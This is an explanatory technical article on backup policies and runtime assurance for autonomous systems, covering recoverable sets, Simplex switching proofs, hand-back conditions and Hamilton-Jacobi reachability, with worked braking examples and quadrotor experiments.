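# Backup and recovery policies that return autonomous systems to safe states

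## What a backup policy must be able to do

A backup policy is a controller that takes over an autonomous system when danger is near and brings it to a safe state, or keeps it in one. The rest of the time, a different controller, the task policy, does the system's job, such as flying a route, driving to an address or stacking boxes. Engineers use this split in aircraft, road vehicles, spacecraft and robots. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) applies it to AI systems that converse with people, where the actions to be checked are the system's replies.

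The idea has many names because people in separate fields kept reinventing it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) lists nine, including "sandboxing", "emergency braking" and "safety filtering". The paper uses the term "runtime assurance", which means keeping an unverified function safe by monitoring and overriding it in operation, instead of fully verifying it beforehand.

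The state of a system, written x, is a set of numbers, such as its position and speed, that is enough to predict what the system will do next. A policy, written π, is a rule that turns a state into an action. At each step the task policy proposes an action, and a third component, the monitor, checks it against a test called the switching condition. If the action fails, the backup policy takes control, and that moment is called the takeover. A reverse condition determines when the task policy gets control back. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) reviews a wide range of such schemes and argues that every one relies on some backup policy, even where the designers never wrote one down as a separate part.

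Designers separate the backup policy from the task policy to make safety easier to verify. Commercial aviation counts a failure as "extremely improbable" at about one in a billion flight hours, and a neural-network controller is often too complex for anyone to demonstrate its safety rigorously. A controller with one narrow job, such as braking, may be simple enough to check thoroughly. The classic Simplex architecture applies this idea by using a verified switch to choose between a complex controller and a simple one. Hobbs and colleagues add that the safety check gets no harder as the task policy grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it each time they change the task policy.

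Hsu and colleagues state as a proposition that, behind a perfect filter, the designer of the task policy can ignore safety and still reach the best performance that safety permits, because the filter blocks only actions that would make a failure unavoidable. Nobody can compute a perfect filter for most real robots. Separating safety from the task policy also adds cost, testing work and parts that can fail, so Hobbs and colleagues advise against it wherever a simple controller could do the whole job. They also don't accept it as a reason to run a task policy that nobody has any confidence in.

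### States that are safe now and already lost

Suppose a vehicle is driving straight at a wall at 10 m/s (36 km/h). It cannot steer, and its brakes can decelerate it at up to 5 m/s². Its state consists of its distance d to the wall and its speed v, and the only safety constraint is that it must not hit the wall. Braking from speed v at deceleration a, it needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. Here that is 100/10 = 10 m, and the stop takes two seconds.

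If the backup policy "brake fully" starts 12 m from the wall, the vehicle stops with 2 m to spare. At 8 m, the vehicle has not yet broken any constraint, but it can no longer avoid a collision. Even under full braking, it hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s a little over a second later.

The safe set, C, holds all states that break no safety constraint now, which for the vehicle means every state with d ≥ 0. The recoverable set, R, holds all states from which a given backup policy can still avoid every violation, which means every state with d ≥ v²/10. At 10 m/s, that requires a distance of at least 10 m, so a vehicle 8 m out is in C but outside R. A monitor that checks only whether the state is in C would trigger at the moment of the crash, too late to prevent it. The switching condition must therefore use R or a smaller set inside it.

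The literature uses "safe set" in two senses. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses it in the sense just given. Hsu and colleagues call C the constraint set and reserve "safe set" for states from which the system can stay in C forever, as does *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026). The doomed vehicle at 8 m is therefore in the safe set under the first definition but not the second.

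The recoverable set depends on the backup policy. A gentler backup that brakes at only 2.5 m/s² needs 20 m to stop the vehicle, so the state at 12 m drops out of R even though the vehicle and the wall are the same. The largest set that any controller could achieve is called the viability kernel. Full braking achieves it in the wall example because no other action stops the vehicle sooner. For more complicated machines, the backup that engineers can build and check usually recovers fewer states, which limits the task policy to a smaller set of states.

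The margin m = d − v²/10 is the distance that would remain after a full stop. Under full braking, m stays constant. At a steady 10 m/s, it shrinks by 10 m every second, so a vehicle 12 m from the wall has 0.2 seconds before it can no longer stop in time. Any delay in sensing, computing or switching uses up part of that time. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems that act in the physical world, lists sufficient lead time for such delays as a requirement of safe switching, along with a justified recoverable region and rules for handing control back.

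### Where the manoeuvre has to end

A vehicle that avoids the wall must not then roll into something else, so the backup policy has to keep it safe indefinitely. No computer can check an endless future step by step, but the policy can bring the system into an invariant set, which is a set of states that the system never leaves under a given controller. For example, a vehicle at rest stays at rest if the controller keeps the brakes on. If the backup manoeuvre ends in an invariant set that lies within C, the system stays safe afterwards, and only the few seconds of the manoeuvre need to be checked. This set is called the terminal safe set, written S₀.

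For cars and aircraft that can land vertically, the terminal safe set can be standing still. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its set may be a loiter circle clear of obstacles. For a spacecraft near another one, Hobbs and colleagues derive a family of orbits that stay clear of the other craft with the engines off. They also note that many terminal safe sets, such as "exactly at rest", have no thickness, so the slightest push takes the system out of them. Designers therefore prefer a backup that also pulls the system back from nearby states.

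Kim and colleagues define these requirements formally. Let φ(t, x) be the state that the system reaches t seconds after it starts from x under the backup policy. The state x is recoverable over a horizon T if φ(t, x) lies in C for every t from 0 to T, and φ(T, x) lies in S₀. A policy is a backup policy for S₀ if it keeps the system in S₀ once the system is there, and if its set of recoverable states extends at least a little beyond S₀ on every side.

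A backup policy doesn't have to be optimal or good at the task, but it must meet a few practical conditions that are easy to overlook on paper. It can command only what the motors and brakes can deliver. It can use only information that is still reliable when the monitor triggers, so a braking policy that needs distance readings from a camera can't be the backup for that camera's failure. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) addresses this condition, using a monitor that looks for signs that the robot's estimate of its own state has become unreliable. The backup manoeuvre must also not cause other harm. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a robot physically attached to another machine, where a sudden evasive move might damage both.

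A backup policy can be learned from data or through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) instead of written by hand, and is then called a recovery policy. The monitor used with it may be a safety critic, a learned function that estimates the probability of a future violation given a state and a proposed action.

### Takeover, correction, reset and stop

In a full takeover, the backup's action completely replaces the task policy's action. The backup does nothing until the vehicle is 10 m from the wall, then brakes hard. The F-16 fighter's automatic ground-collision avoidance system works this way, using a fixed roll-and-pull-up manoeuvre. Wang and colleagues describe switching at the boundary as the least restrictive approach in principle, but if the task policy keeps heading for the boundary, the backup repeatedly takes over and releases control. This chattering wears out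 actuators and unsettles passengers. One remedy is to latch the takeover, so that the backup keeps control until the system meets a separate release condition. Some backups, which Hobbs and colleagues call reversionary controllers, never hand control back and instead complete the task in a simpler way.

A small correction changes the proposed action only as far as necessary. One common tool is the control barrier function, a formula that limits how fast the safety margin may shrink. Suppose a margin of m metres may shrink by at most m metres per second. At 20 m from the wall and 10 m/s, the margin is 10 m, and the vehicle can just hold its speed. The same speed requires braking of 2.5 m/s² at 15 m and the full 5 m/s² at 10 m. The intervention is smooth, but under this rule it begins twice as far from the wall as the hard switch does. In one version that Kim and colleagues review, the backup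 policy is used only to work out which states are recoverable, and an optimiser then picks the permitted action closest to the proposed one.

A reset takes the system back to a starting state so that the task can begin again. The vehicle reverses to its start line, a robot arm puts the block back where it found it, a software agent restores a saved copy of the files. This suits training, where a learner needs a great many fresh attempts. It depends on the damage being reversible, and a broken glass or a sent email is not. (Some latched systems also demand a reset of a different sort, a supervised restart of the computer, before the task policy may resume.)

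A stop ends the task. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes it as a policy that must reach a minimal risk condition within a finite time and respect the safety constraints throughout. The minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state for an automated vehicle that cannot or should not continue its trip. A stop may involve the same pedal inputs as a takeover, but after a takeover the task policy may plan another route and drive on. After a stop, the vehicle stays in place until somebody deals with it, so where it stops matters.

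### Trigger, trust and cost

The monitor that triggers a takeover can err by missing a danger or by intervening unnecessarily, which is called a nuisance takeover. How to weigh these errors depends on the machine. Lift doors that reopen for nobody are a small annoyance compared with doors that close on a passenger, so a designer can accept many false alarms there. Hsu and colleagues include this asymmetry in their definition of a monitor. It may approve an action only if the backup policy is guaranteed to keep the system safe afterwards, but it may also reject actions that would have been safe.

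Whether a backup policy deserves trust depends partly on its monitor. A theorem in *Human-AI Safety* holds for any backup policy, as long as the monitor can accurately predict whether that backup will succeed. Under that condition, a weak backup leads to more takeovers but not more crashes. The question "who checks the checker?", raised by Hobbs and colleagues, then applies because safety depends on the monitor's predictions.

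Relying on a backup policy can reduce task performance. A robot that never moves is perfectly safe, but Hsu and colleagues note that some customers may return it. They also describe prototype self-driving cars that failed to find a safe gap on a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead. Kim and colleagues attribute much of the performance loss to the way backup-based methods often judge safety, which is by whether the backup manoeuvre would work and not by where the task policy is heading. If the vehicle could steer, and its task policy was about to turn into a side road 9 m before the wall, a monitor that considers only straight-line braking would still brake hard.

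No single kind of evidence answers all of these questions well. A proof can completely settle when the backup must take over and whether it will work, but only for a model of the system. If the road is wet and the brakes deliver 4 m/s² where the proof assumed 5, a monitor that waits until the vehicle is 10 m from the wall hands over too late to stop. The vehicle hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s, even though the proof is still correct for its model. Hsu and colleagues respond to the complaint that guarantees promise "absolute safety" by reading them as statements of the conditions under which a specified failure will not occur. A proof can also rank methods by how much they interfere with the task. Kim and colleagues show that one method leaves the task policy alone in every state where another does, and possibly in more, but an operator cannot tell from the ranking alone how many minutes or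 deliveries the difference amounts to.

In experiments, researchers count takeovers, time how long the backup stays in control each time, and compare task scores with and without it. The results hold for the situations tested, and a thousand trials will almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in a billion hours. Service records can show how often takeovers happen in real use, how many looked unnecessary, and whether operators left the system switched on. But they don't include what would have happened without a takeover, so any claim that a takeover prevented an accident depends on some reconstruction of events.

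Incident reports are the best place to find failures that nobody modelled, such as a monitor that raised no alarm, a backup that made things worse, or a transfer of control that went wrong halfway. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* observes that the logic for handing over between redundant systems has its own failure modes, which the literature on safety algorithms under-represents. Because incident reports leave out uneventful hours of operation, they can show that a failure is possible but give little evidence of how common it is.

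## Proofs about switching in the Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s. One aim was to let industrial and military operators install new control software in running systems, with an older, trusted controller ready to take over if the new one failed. Sha set out the general principle in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation, *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, which Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

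In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with a sorting program. Bubble sort is slow but short enough to prove correct, while a faster program is too complicated to prove. The system runs the fast program first, in its own virtual machine, where it can rearrange the items in the list but not add, delete or alter any. Without that restriction, an empty list would pass as sorted. A verified checker then reads through the result once to confirm it is in order, and a timer stops the fast program if it exceeds its specified time. If the fast program fails either test, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, regardless of how the fast program works.

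Course slides from the University of Illinois turn this into a graded exercise, in which a correct and fast program earns an A, a correct but slow one a B, and an incorrect one an F. A student with a 50% chance of getting the fast program right risks an F if he submits it alone, but can get no worse than a B if he uses bubble sort as a backup. Purdue University's slides, *Using simplicity to control complexity*, omit the checker and pass the fast program's output through bubble sort, which finishes quickly when the list is already in order.

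Control is harder than sorting because a vehicle can't undo a command it has acted on, and often nobody can tell whether a steering command is the right one. In Sha's solution, the monitor checks only whether the backup policy could still keep the system stable after the command. It rejects any command that might make that impossible and accepts the rest, giving them "the benefit of doubt".

Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex software that Boeing developed for that aircraft. Its secondary controller is based on control laws from the older 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years when Sha wrote. In Sha's account, the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the states that the secondary controller can stabilise, which are in effect the recoverable set. Trust in the 747 laws comes from their long service, not from a proof. Whether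 simple backups are more reliable than the policies they back up is an empirical question.

### The proof by induction

Let f(x, u) be the state the system reaches one control period after taking action u in state x. Let β be the backup policy and R its recoverable set. If x is in R, then f(x, β(x)) is also in R, because if β can avoid every violation starting from x, it can still do so after its first step. The monitor allows a proposed action u only if f(x, u) is in R, and otherwise substitutes β(x).

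Suppose the system starts in R. At the first step, if the monitor allows the proposed action, the next state is in R by the monitor's rule. If the backup acts instead, the next state is in R by the property of the backup. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so the system never leaves R. Since every state in R satisfies the safety constraints, the system stays safe.

The proof assumes nothing about the task policy, so commands could come from a neural network, a random number generator or a human. One of Sha's examples is a hospital pump that gives a patient more morphine at the push of a button. Engineers cannot verify the patient's behavior, but the pump as a whole has to be safe whatever the patient does.

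The proof is short because it relies heavily on its assumptions. The monitor must have the correct current state, and f must predict the next one correctly, accounting for what the brakes and motors can deliver. The constraints must not change, so a wall that moves towards the vehicle would need a different model. The system must also not break a constraint between two checks and return to R before the second.

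Sha adds three requirements for the software. "Protection" means that a fault in the complex component must not corrupt the backup or the software around it, for instance by overwriting its memory. One of Sha's projects puts the backup on a separate programmable chip, where operating-system faults can't reach it. "Timeliness" means that the backup must meet its deadlines, even if the task policy is using too much processor time. "Fault tolerance" means that the backup must work correctly despite every fault in the fault model, the designers' list of what may go wrong. If that list includes sensor dropouts but not worn brake pads, the guarantee doesn't hold when the pads are worn.

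### Why the takeover comes at 17.35 m

The earlier limit of 10 m for a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s depends on the backup being able to act at any instant. Suppose instead that the monitor checks every 0.5 s and the task policy may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² between checks.

In the worst case, the vehicle covers 10 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 5.25 m before the next check and reaches 11 m/s. From that speed it needs 11²/10 = 12.1 m to stop. The backup must therefore take over if a check finds the vehicle less than 5.25 + 12.1 = 17.35 m from the wall. For a control period η, a maximum acceleration a and a braking deceleration b, the task policy may keep control only if

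d ≥ vη + aη²/2 + (v + aη)²/(2b).

Checking every 0.25 s instead would move the line in to 13.6 m. If the computer could run up to 0.1 s late, the line would move out to 18.9 m. The worst case usually doesn't happen. A vehicle that starts to brake at 17.35 m stops 7.35 m short of the wall, and the task policy can't use that space.

### What a switching condition can test

A monitor can test several things besides the worst case. The table shows five kinds of switching condition applied to the same vehicle at 10 m/s, with checks every half-second.

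| What the monitor tests | When the backup takes over | Distance from the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Current state | The vehicle is outside R | 10 m, which is too late |
| Proposed action | This command would take the vehicle outside R | 12.85 m if the command is to brake at 2 m/s², 15 m to hold speed, 17.35 m to accelerate at 2 m/s² |
| Worst-case next state | Any permitted command could take it outside R | 17.35 m |
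| Predicted time to violation | Too little time remains before the backup must act | 25 m for a limit of 1.5 s at steady speed |
| Monitor's own uncertainty | The estimate of the state is too poor | 18.35 m if the worst-case rule allows for a 1 m sensor error, any distance if the sensor has failed |

Testing only the current state fails because the vehicle keeps moving between checks. A vehicle 10.1 m from the wall passes the test, but half a second later it is about 5 m away and can no longer brake in time to avoid hitting it.

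Testing the proposed action restricts the task policy less, because a command to brake gently isn't treated as a command to accelerate. Hobbs and colleagues build their standard Simplex algorithm on this test. The monitor must receive each command before the machine carries it out and predict its effect accurately.

In *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020) estimate the worst-case loss of safety margin over one control period by multiplying the fastest rate at which the margin could shrink in the current state by the length of the period. For the vehicle, that rate is 14 m/s, which gives an allowance of 7 m and a takeover at 17 m. The actual loss is 7.35 m, because the rate rises as the vehicle speeds up. A vehicle 17.1 m from the wall would therefore pass the test, accelerate, and then hit the wall despite full braking. With a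 control period of 0.1 s, the error is less than 2 cm, so a small buffer would cover it. A monitor that uses this estimate still needs either that buffer or a bound on the error before the induction strictly applies.

Time is a convenient measure because the same limit can apply at many speeds. A time limit can also mark when a takeover is too early, as well as when it is too late. For the F-16's ground-collision system, Hobbs and colleagues describe a criterion that counts a takeover as nuisance-free if it happens with less than 1.5 s left before the manoeuvre would scrape the ground.

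A monitor can also check how reliable its information is. Crenshaw worked on a laboratory testbed where small cars sometimes collided because a camera system misjudged their positions. The revised camera system gives a confidence estimate for each car's location, and a car stops if that confidence is low. Stopping works as the backup there because it doesn't require an accurate location.

### Handing control back

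The simplest reverse condition returns control to the task policy as soon as the forward condition no longer holds. For the vehicle, this causes chattering. The backup takes over just under 17.35 m from the wall and brakes for half a second, which leaves the vehicle 12.98 m away and moving at 7.5 m/s. At that speed the worst-case rule requires only 11.23 m, so the task policy gets control back and accelerates. Half a second later, the vehicle is 8.98 m away and moving at 8.5 m/s. The rule now requires 13.53 m, so the backup takes over again.

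All of these states are recoverable, so the safety proof still holds. But the vehicle lurches towards the wall, alternating between full braking and acceleration. Mehmood and colleagues saw a similar effect when they simulated a microgrid, a small local electricity network. The voltage stayed within its limits, but it jumped each time the system switched controllers.

Their remedy is a margin between the two conditions. A wide margin prevents chattering, but it can also leave the vehicle stuck. The task policy gets control back only if no action it could take over the next m control periods would move the vehicle out of R. If the monitor computes this exactly with m = 4, the vehicle has to come to a complete stop, 7.35 m from the wall, before the task policy may drive again. The task policy can then accelerate for two seconds before the next takeover, which brings the vehicle to rest 1.75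 m from the wall. Four periods of acceleration would require 5.6 m, so the monitor never returns control, even if the task policy would only reverse away from the wall.

A minimum dwell time is a cruder method that keeps the backup in control for a fixed period after each takeover, whatever the state. The safety proof does not cover the instability that can arise when a system alternates too quickly between two controllers, even if each is stable alone. Dwell times also address this problem by giving disturbances time to die down between switches, but a fixed period long enough for the worst disturbance is too long for most others.

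*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich et al., 2026) replaces the fixed time with a test of the state. The backup returns control once the robot is inside a small ellipse around its target, or a slightly smaller copy if the designer wants an extra margin. Jäger et al. argue that any switching inside the ellipse is stable. This holds if every controller brings the robot closer to the target by the same measure, but an unverified task policy may not, so safety after the handback still depends on the forward condition. In their simulations, shrinking the ellipse by up to 20% made no systematic difference to how well the robot kept to its path.

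### How designers find the recoverable set

In the wall example, one line of algebra gives R. Most machines need a more general method, and the classical choice is a Lyapunov function, V(x), which behaves like stored energy. It is zero at a resting point, positive everywhere else, and falls continuously while the backup is in control. If V starts at or below some value c, it stays at or below c, so the states with V(x) ≤ c form an invariant set. The designer picks the largest c for which all these states satisfy the safety constraints.

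Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a damped mass on a spring whose position x₁ and velocity x₂ must both stay between −1 and 1. Under their backup controller, the velocity changes at the rate −x₁ − x₂. They use the function V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂², which changes at the rate −0.2x₁² − 2x₂² as the mass moves. This rate is negative everywhere except at the origin. The states with V ≤ 1 form an ellipse inside the permitted square that covers about 69% of it. A monitor can check whether a state is in the ellipse with a few multiplications.

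A computer can search for such a function if the system is linear under the backup, meaning that it follows ẋ = Ax for some matrix A. The designer writes V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a matrix of unknown weights. V falls along every motion if AᵀP + PA is negative definite, which means that xᵀ(AᵀP + PA)x is below zero for every nonzero x. This condition is a linear matrix inequality because the unknowns appear only linearly, and standard solvers handle such inequalities efficiently. The designer can write the safety constraints in the same form and have the solver find the ellipsoid with the largest volume that fits inside them.

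An ellipsoid often fits the true recoverable set badly, and barrier certificates are less restrictive. A barrier certificate is a function h that is positive inside a candidate set and zero on its boundary. The proof only has to show that the backup never pushes h below zero on that boundary, so the system doesn't have to settle anywhere. The wall margin m = d − v²/10 works this way because full braking keeps it constant. For systems described by polynomials, a solver can search for h with sum-of-squares programming, which proves that an expression is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. The computation grows quickly with the number of state variables.

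Jäger and colleagues compare how much computation these approaches need at run time. Formulas and ellipsoids that the designer computes in advance take little computation to check but exclude some recoverable states. Proofs that the machine computes as it runs, as in Black-Box Simplex, exclude fewer, but may not finish before the next command is due.

### Systems with several parts

A modern vehicle has several controllers, such as one that picks destinations and another that steers. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) considers the case where each controller has its own task policy and backup. With n such components, 2ⁿ combinations of controllers could be active. Each combination has a recoverable set to compute, so ten components would require 1,024 of these sets.

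Phan and colleagues use contracts so that engineers can prove each part of the system separately. A contract states what a component guarantees if the other components meet certain assumptions. For example, if the navigation component guarantees p unconditionally, and the mission planner guarantees q whenever p holds, then the two together guarantee q.

The test case is a small ground rover that must never run out of power. The mission planner's backup sends the rover back to the last power station it visited. The navigation component's backup guarantees that the trip back will use no more energy than the trip out did. This guarantee is enough to set the planner's switching condition. If the rover has used 30 watt-hours since the last station and can use at most 0.5 in one step, it must turn back unless it has at least 31 watt-hours left, which covers up to 0.5 for the next step and up to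 30.5 for the return trip.

Navigation's task policy gives no such guarantee about energy, so when the planner switches to its backup, navigation must switch too, even if nothing is wrong with its steering. Phan and colleagues call this coordinated switching and use it to prove that the rover neither runs out of power nor hits a stationary obstacle.

Without coordination, backups can conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and cross a geofence, a virtual boundary it must not pass. One design deals with the most critical danger first, so the aircraft may avoid the ground and then fly through the geofence. A separate proof for each backup doesn't rule this out.

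Groups of robots add another difficulty because no robot can predict what its neighbours will do next. Suppose two robots are approaching each other and must brake at a combined 6 m/s² to avoid a collision. Mehmood and colleagues split the requirement equally, so each robot's backup must contribute 3 m/s². This is stricter than necessary, since 2 and 4 would also work, but it means the robots don't have to negotiate. If one robot is still running its task policy, its own worst-case check covers the pair. Together, these cases extend the induction to the whole group.

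The proof assumes that every robot senses its neighbours accurately and that all robots run their checks simultaneously, though Mehmood and colleagues say they can relax the timing assumption. The proof also assumes that the backup always has at least one permitted action. A robot crowded by neighbours on several sides may have none, and Jäger and colleagues list conflicting constraints and actuator limits among the reasons optimisations of this kind fail.

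Mehmood and colleagues simulated a flock of 15 robots for 50 seconds. Under the task policy alone, several robots came too close to each other before the flock settled at about 40 seconds. With Simplex, none did, and the flock settled at about 18 seconds. On average, a robot spent 2.47% of the time under its backup. The comparison used only one run of each kind, from the same starting positions, so it illustrates the method but gives little evidence of how much Simplex typically impairs performance.

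### Several backup candidates for one robot

Jäger and colleagues (October 2026) give a wheeled delivery robot two backups for staying within 1 m of a planned path. Both steer towards a point further along the path, but one has a target speed of 1 m/s and the other 1.5 m/s. The slower backup can recover from more states, while the faster one usually returns to the path sooner. The task policy keeps control as long as at least one backup could recover, so the usable region includes every state that either backup can recover from.

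After a takeover, the robot may switch to the other backup only if that backup is guaranteed to recover from the predicted state and has a shorter maximum recovery time. Each switch shortens that time, so the robot can switch only a limited number of times per recovery.

The recoverable set also depends on how sharply the path bends. Jäger and colleagues divide bends into narrow ranges. For each range, they compute in advance the states from which the backup keeps the vehicle within 1 m of the path and brings it into the small ellipse around the path. This took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the backup. While driving, the monitor combines only the results for the ranges that match the path ahead, so it doesn't have to allow for a sharp right-hand bend when the path bends gently left. Each decision took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, out of a control period of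 50 ms.

In simulations that used the same equations as the proof, the method worked as predicted. The researchers reversed the task policy's steering for three seconds in each of 1,000 runs per setup, and the robot never strayed more than 1 m from the path. With both backups available, the robot was on average 0.44 m off the path when a backup took over, compared with 0.41 m for the slow backup alone and 0.39 m for the fast one. Having both backups therefore let the task policy go a few centimetres farther off the path before a takeover, though the comparison with the slow backup is imperfect because the task policy also drove more slowly in that setup.

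With the same one-step prediction, which looks 0.05 s ahead, the real robot left the 1 m corridor in every setup, by more than 10 m in the worst case. Predicting 10 steps ahead kept the robot inside with either backup alone. With both backups available, it still left the corridor in 3 of 43 takeovers, by up to 11 cm, when control went to the faster backup, even though having both was safe in theory. At 15 steps, the robot stayed inside the corridor in every setup, and the largest deviation was 0.68 m.

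The proof's model left out wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits. A longer prediction, of 15 steps, compensated for them, but Jäger and colleagues found that length by testing, so the guarantee on the real robot depends on those tests as well as on the proof. In another experiment, a neural network trained on human driving controlled the robot on an urban track, with a 12-step prediction. Over three runs, the robot stayed within 0.41 m of the path and needed about one brief takeover per run. The researchers suggest including the missing physics in the offline calculation, so that a proof can set the prediction length.

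## Proofs from computing every recoverable state with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes every state from which some controller could keep the machine safe, along with a backup policy that does so. The engineer supplies the safety constraints, a model of the machine, and a range for the forces that the model leaves out. Ellipsoids and barrier certificates usually cover only part of this recoverable set, and they start from an existing backup policy.

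Hamilton-Jacobi reachability treats safety as a game between the controller and an imaginary opponent. The controller picks actions that keep the system within its constraints, while the opponent picks the disturbance, such as wind or a slippery road, that is most likely to cause a violation. The opponent can choose any disturbance within a given range at any moment. It can react to the controller's current action but can't foresee later ones. A controller that keeps the system safe against this opponent also keeps it safe against any other disturbances in that range.

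### The equation for the worst margin

Let l(x) be the safety margin in state x, which is negative when the system violates a constraint and zero or positive otherwise. For the vehicle and the wall, l is the distance d. The value V(x) is the smallest margin the system ever reaches from x if the controller and the opponent both play as well as they can. The controller can avoid every violation if V(x) is zero or more; otherwise the opponent can force one.

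For a system that moves in steps, V satisfies

V(x) = min{ l(x), max_u min_w V(f(x, u, w)) }

where u is the action, w is the disturbance and f gives the next state. For each action, min_w finds the worst next state that the disturbance could cause, and max_u then picks the action whose worst case is best. The outer minimum compares that result with l(x), because the smallest margin over the whole future occurs either now or later. V appears on both sides, so the computer starts with V = l and applies the right-hand side repeatedly until the values stop changing. The best action in each state gives the backup policy.

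Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, use the continuous-time version. Here f is the rate at which the state changes, and once the calculation has settled, V satisfies

min{ l(x) − V(x), max_u min_w ∇V(x)·f(x, u, w) } = 0.

The first term ensures that V never exceeds the present margin. The second is the rate at which V changes under best play, where ∇V lists how strongly V depends on each state variable. Neither term can be negative, and at least one must be zero. V therefore stays constant under best play while the worst moment still lies ahead.

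The wall example satisfies this equation with V = d − v²/(2a), where a is the maximum braking deceleration. The distance d shrinks at rate v, and braking at u reduces v at rate u, so V changes at the rate −v + vu/a. This rate is zero under full braking and −10 m/s when coasting at 10 m/s, as in the earlier calculation.

### The least-restrictive rule

While V(x) is above zero, the task policy may take any action. When V(x) reaches zero, the backup takes over and chooses the action that most increases V, or at least keeps it from falling.

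Under the same model, no supervisor that guarantees safety can give the task policy more freedom than this rule does. Where V is positive, the rule forbids nothing. If another supervisor allowed an action that took V below zero, the opponent could then force a violation whatever the controller did next. For a given model, the rule is the perfect filter that Hsu and colleagues describe.

At the boundary where the backup has to act, several actions may keep V from falling, and a supervisor could let the task policy choose among them. Fisac and colleagues instead impose the action that raises V fastest, because this gives some protection if the model is wrong. The takeover rule assumes continuous checking, so a monitor that checks every half-second needs the extra distance that moved the takeover to 17.35 m.

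A least-restrictive rule doesn't necessarily produce the fewest takeovers. Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues point out in *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* that a learning controller that doesn't account for the boundary may keep steering into it. The resulting chattering slows learning. They address this by including safety in what the task policy learns to optimise.

The assumed disturbance can decide whether a takeover happens. At 12 m from the wall and 10 m/s, with dependable braking of 5 m/s², V is 12 − 100/10 = +2 m, and the task policy keeps control. If the road may reduce braking to 4 m/s², the worst case is 4 m/s², and V is 12 − 100/8 = −0.5 m. Under that assumption, the backup should have taken over at 12.5 m. On a dry road, that takeover would come 2.5 m earlier than necessary.

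### Learning the disturbance in flight

Assuming too wide a range of disturbances makes the set of permitted states small or even empty, but if the range is too narrow, the proof no longer covers the real machine. Gillula and Tomlin (2012), in *Reducing Conservativeness in Safety Guarantees by Learning Disturbances Online*, let the machine estimate the range itself. A quadrotor, a helicopter with four rotors, used reinforcement learning to control its altitude while a reachability-based controller supervised it. During the flights, the system modelled how the worst disturbance varied from state to state and periodically recomputed the permitted set. The learned controller outperformed the researchers' hand-tuned one, and the quadrotor stayed safe throughout.

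The same kind of supervisor can enforce constraints other than avoiding a crash. In *Guaranteeing safe online machine learning via reachability analysis* (Gillula, 2013), a quadrotor must keep a ground vehicle within its field of view while learning how the vehicle moves. The disturbance is the vehicle's driving, which is unknown but bounded.

Akametalu and colleagues object that the 2012 method has no principled way to handle outliers, measurement noise or states that the machine has never visited. They instead use a Gaussian process, which estimates an unknown function from scattered measurements and gives the uncertainty of each estimate. The quadrotor compares its measured acceleration with the model's prediction and treats the difference as a measurement of the disturbance. In their experiments, Fisac and colleagues assume that the disturbance at each state lies within its 95% confidence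 interval. The 95% applies to each state separately, so it doesn't mean that a whole flight has a 95% chance of being safe.

Their other addition is a check on the model between updates. It works because the backup can keep V at or above any nonnegative level, not just zero. Suppose oil covers the last metre before the wall, and the model doesn't include it. The guarantee for V ≥ 0 is then wrong. But a vehicle that keeps V at 1 m or more can always stop at least 1 m from the wall, so it never touches the oil, and the guarantee for V ≥ 1 m still holds. The disturbance range has to be right only along the edge of the region that the backup keeps the system in.

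Akametalu and colleagues use this directly: their controller shrinks the permitted region to the current level of V when the measured disturbance comes close to the edge of its assumed range. Fisac and colleagues compute the probability that the assumed range is correct, given the latest data, and the backup takes over if that probability falls below a threshold. Ideally, the calculation would cover a whole level of V at once, but their numerical methods could handle only about 25 points together, so in the experiments they checked only the current state. This gives a weaker guarantee that V is unlikely to fall at that moment.

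They tested the framework in three quadrotor experiments with a floor at 0 m and a ceiling at 2.8 m. In the first, the learning controller started in mid-air with every weight set to zero, so it did nothing and the quadrotor fell. The backup commanded full thrust and stopped the fall just above the floor. The quadrotor then hovered near the boundary as control switched between the learner and the backup, and the learner gained little from the time the backup was flying. At about 40 seconds, the quadrotor climbed away. By 60 seconds, it was roughly following its target, which alternated between 1.5 m and 0.1 m. The backup then stepped in only during the steep descents, and the quadrotor never crashed during the experiment.

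In the second experiment, the quadrotor revised its disturbance range. After 10 seconds of data, it computed a new permitted set in about 2 seconds. This set was too large, so without the check the quadrotor could have hit the floor. The measured disturbances kept approaching the edge of the new range, which triggered the check, and the backup repeatedly kept the quadrotor away from the floor. A further update, based on 20 seconds of data, produced a more accurate set, and the check triggered no more takeovers.

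In the third experiment, the researchers switched on a fan near the floor about 45 seconds into the flight. The model allowed for disturbances of up to 2 m/s² in either direction but did not include the fan. Without the check, the quadrotor hit the ground several times. With it, the backup took over when the airflow no longer matched the model, and the quadrotor stayed out of the affected area for the rest of the flight. The researchers present one trajectory per condition, so the result demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how reliably it works.

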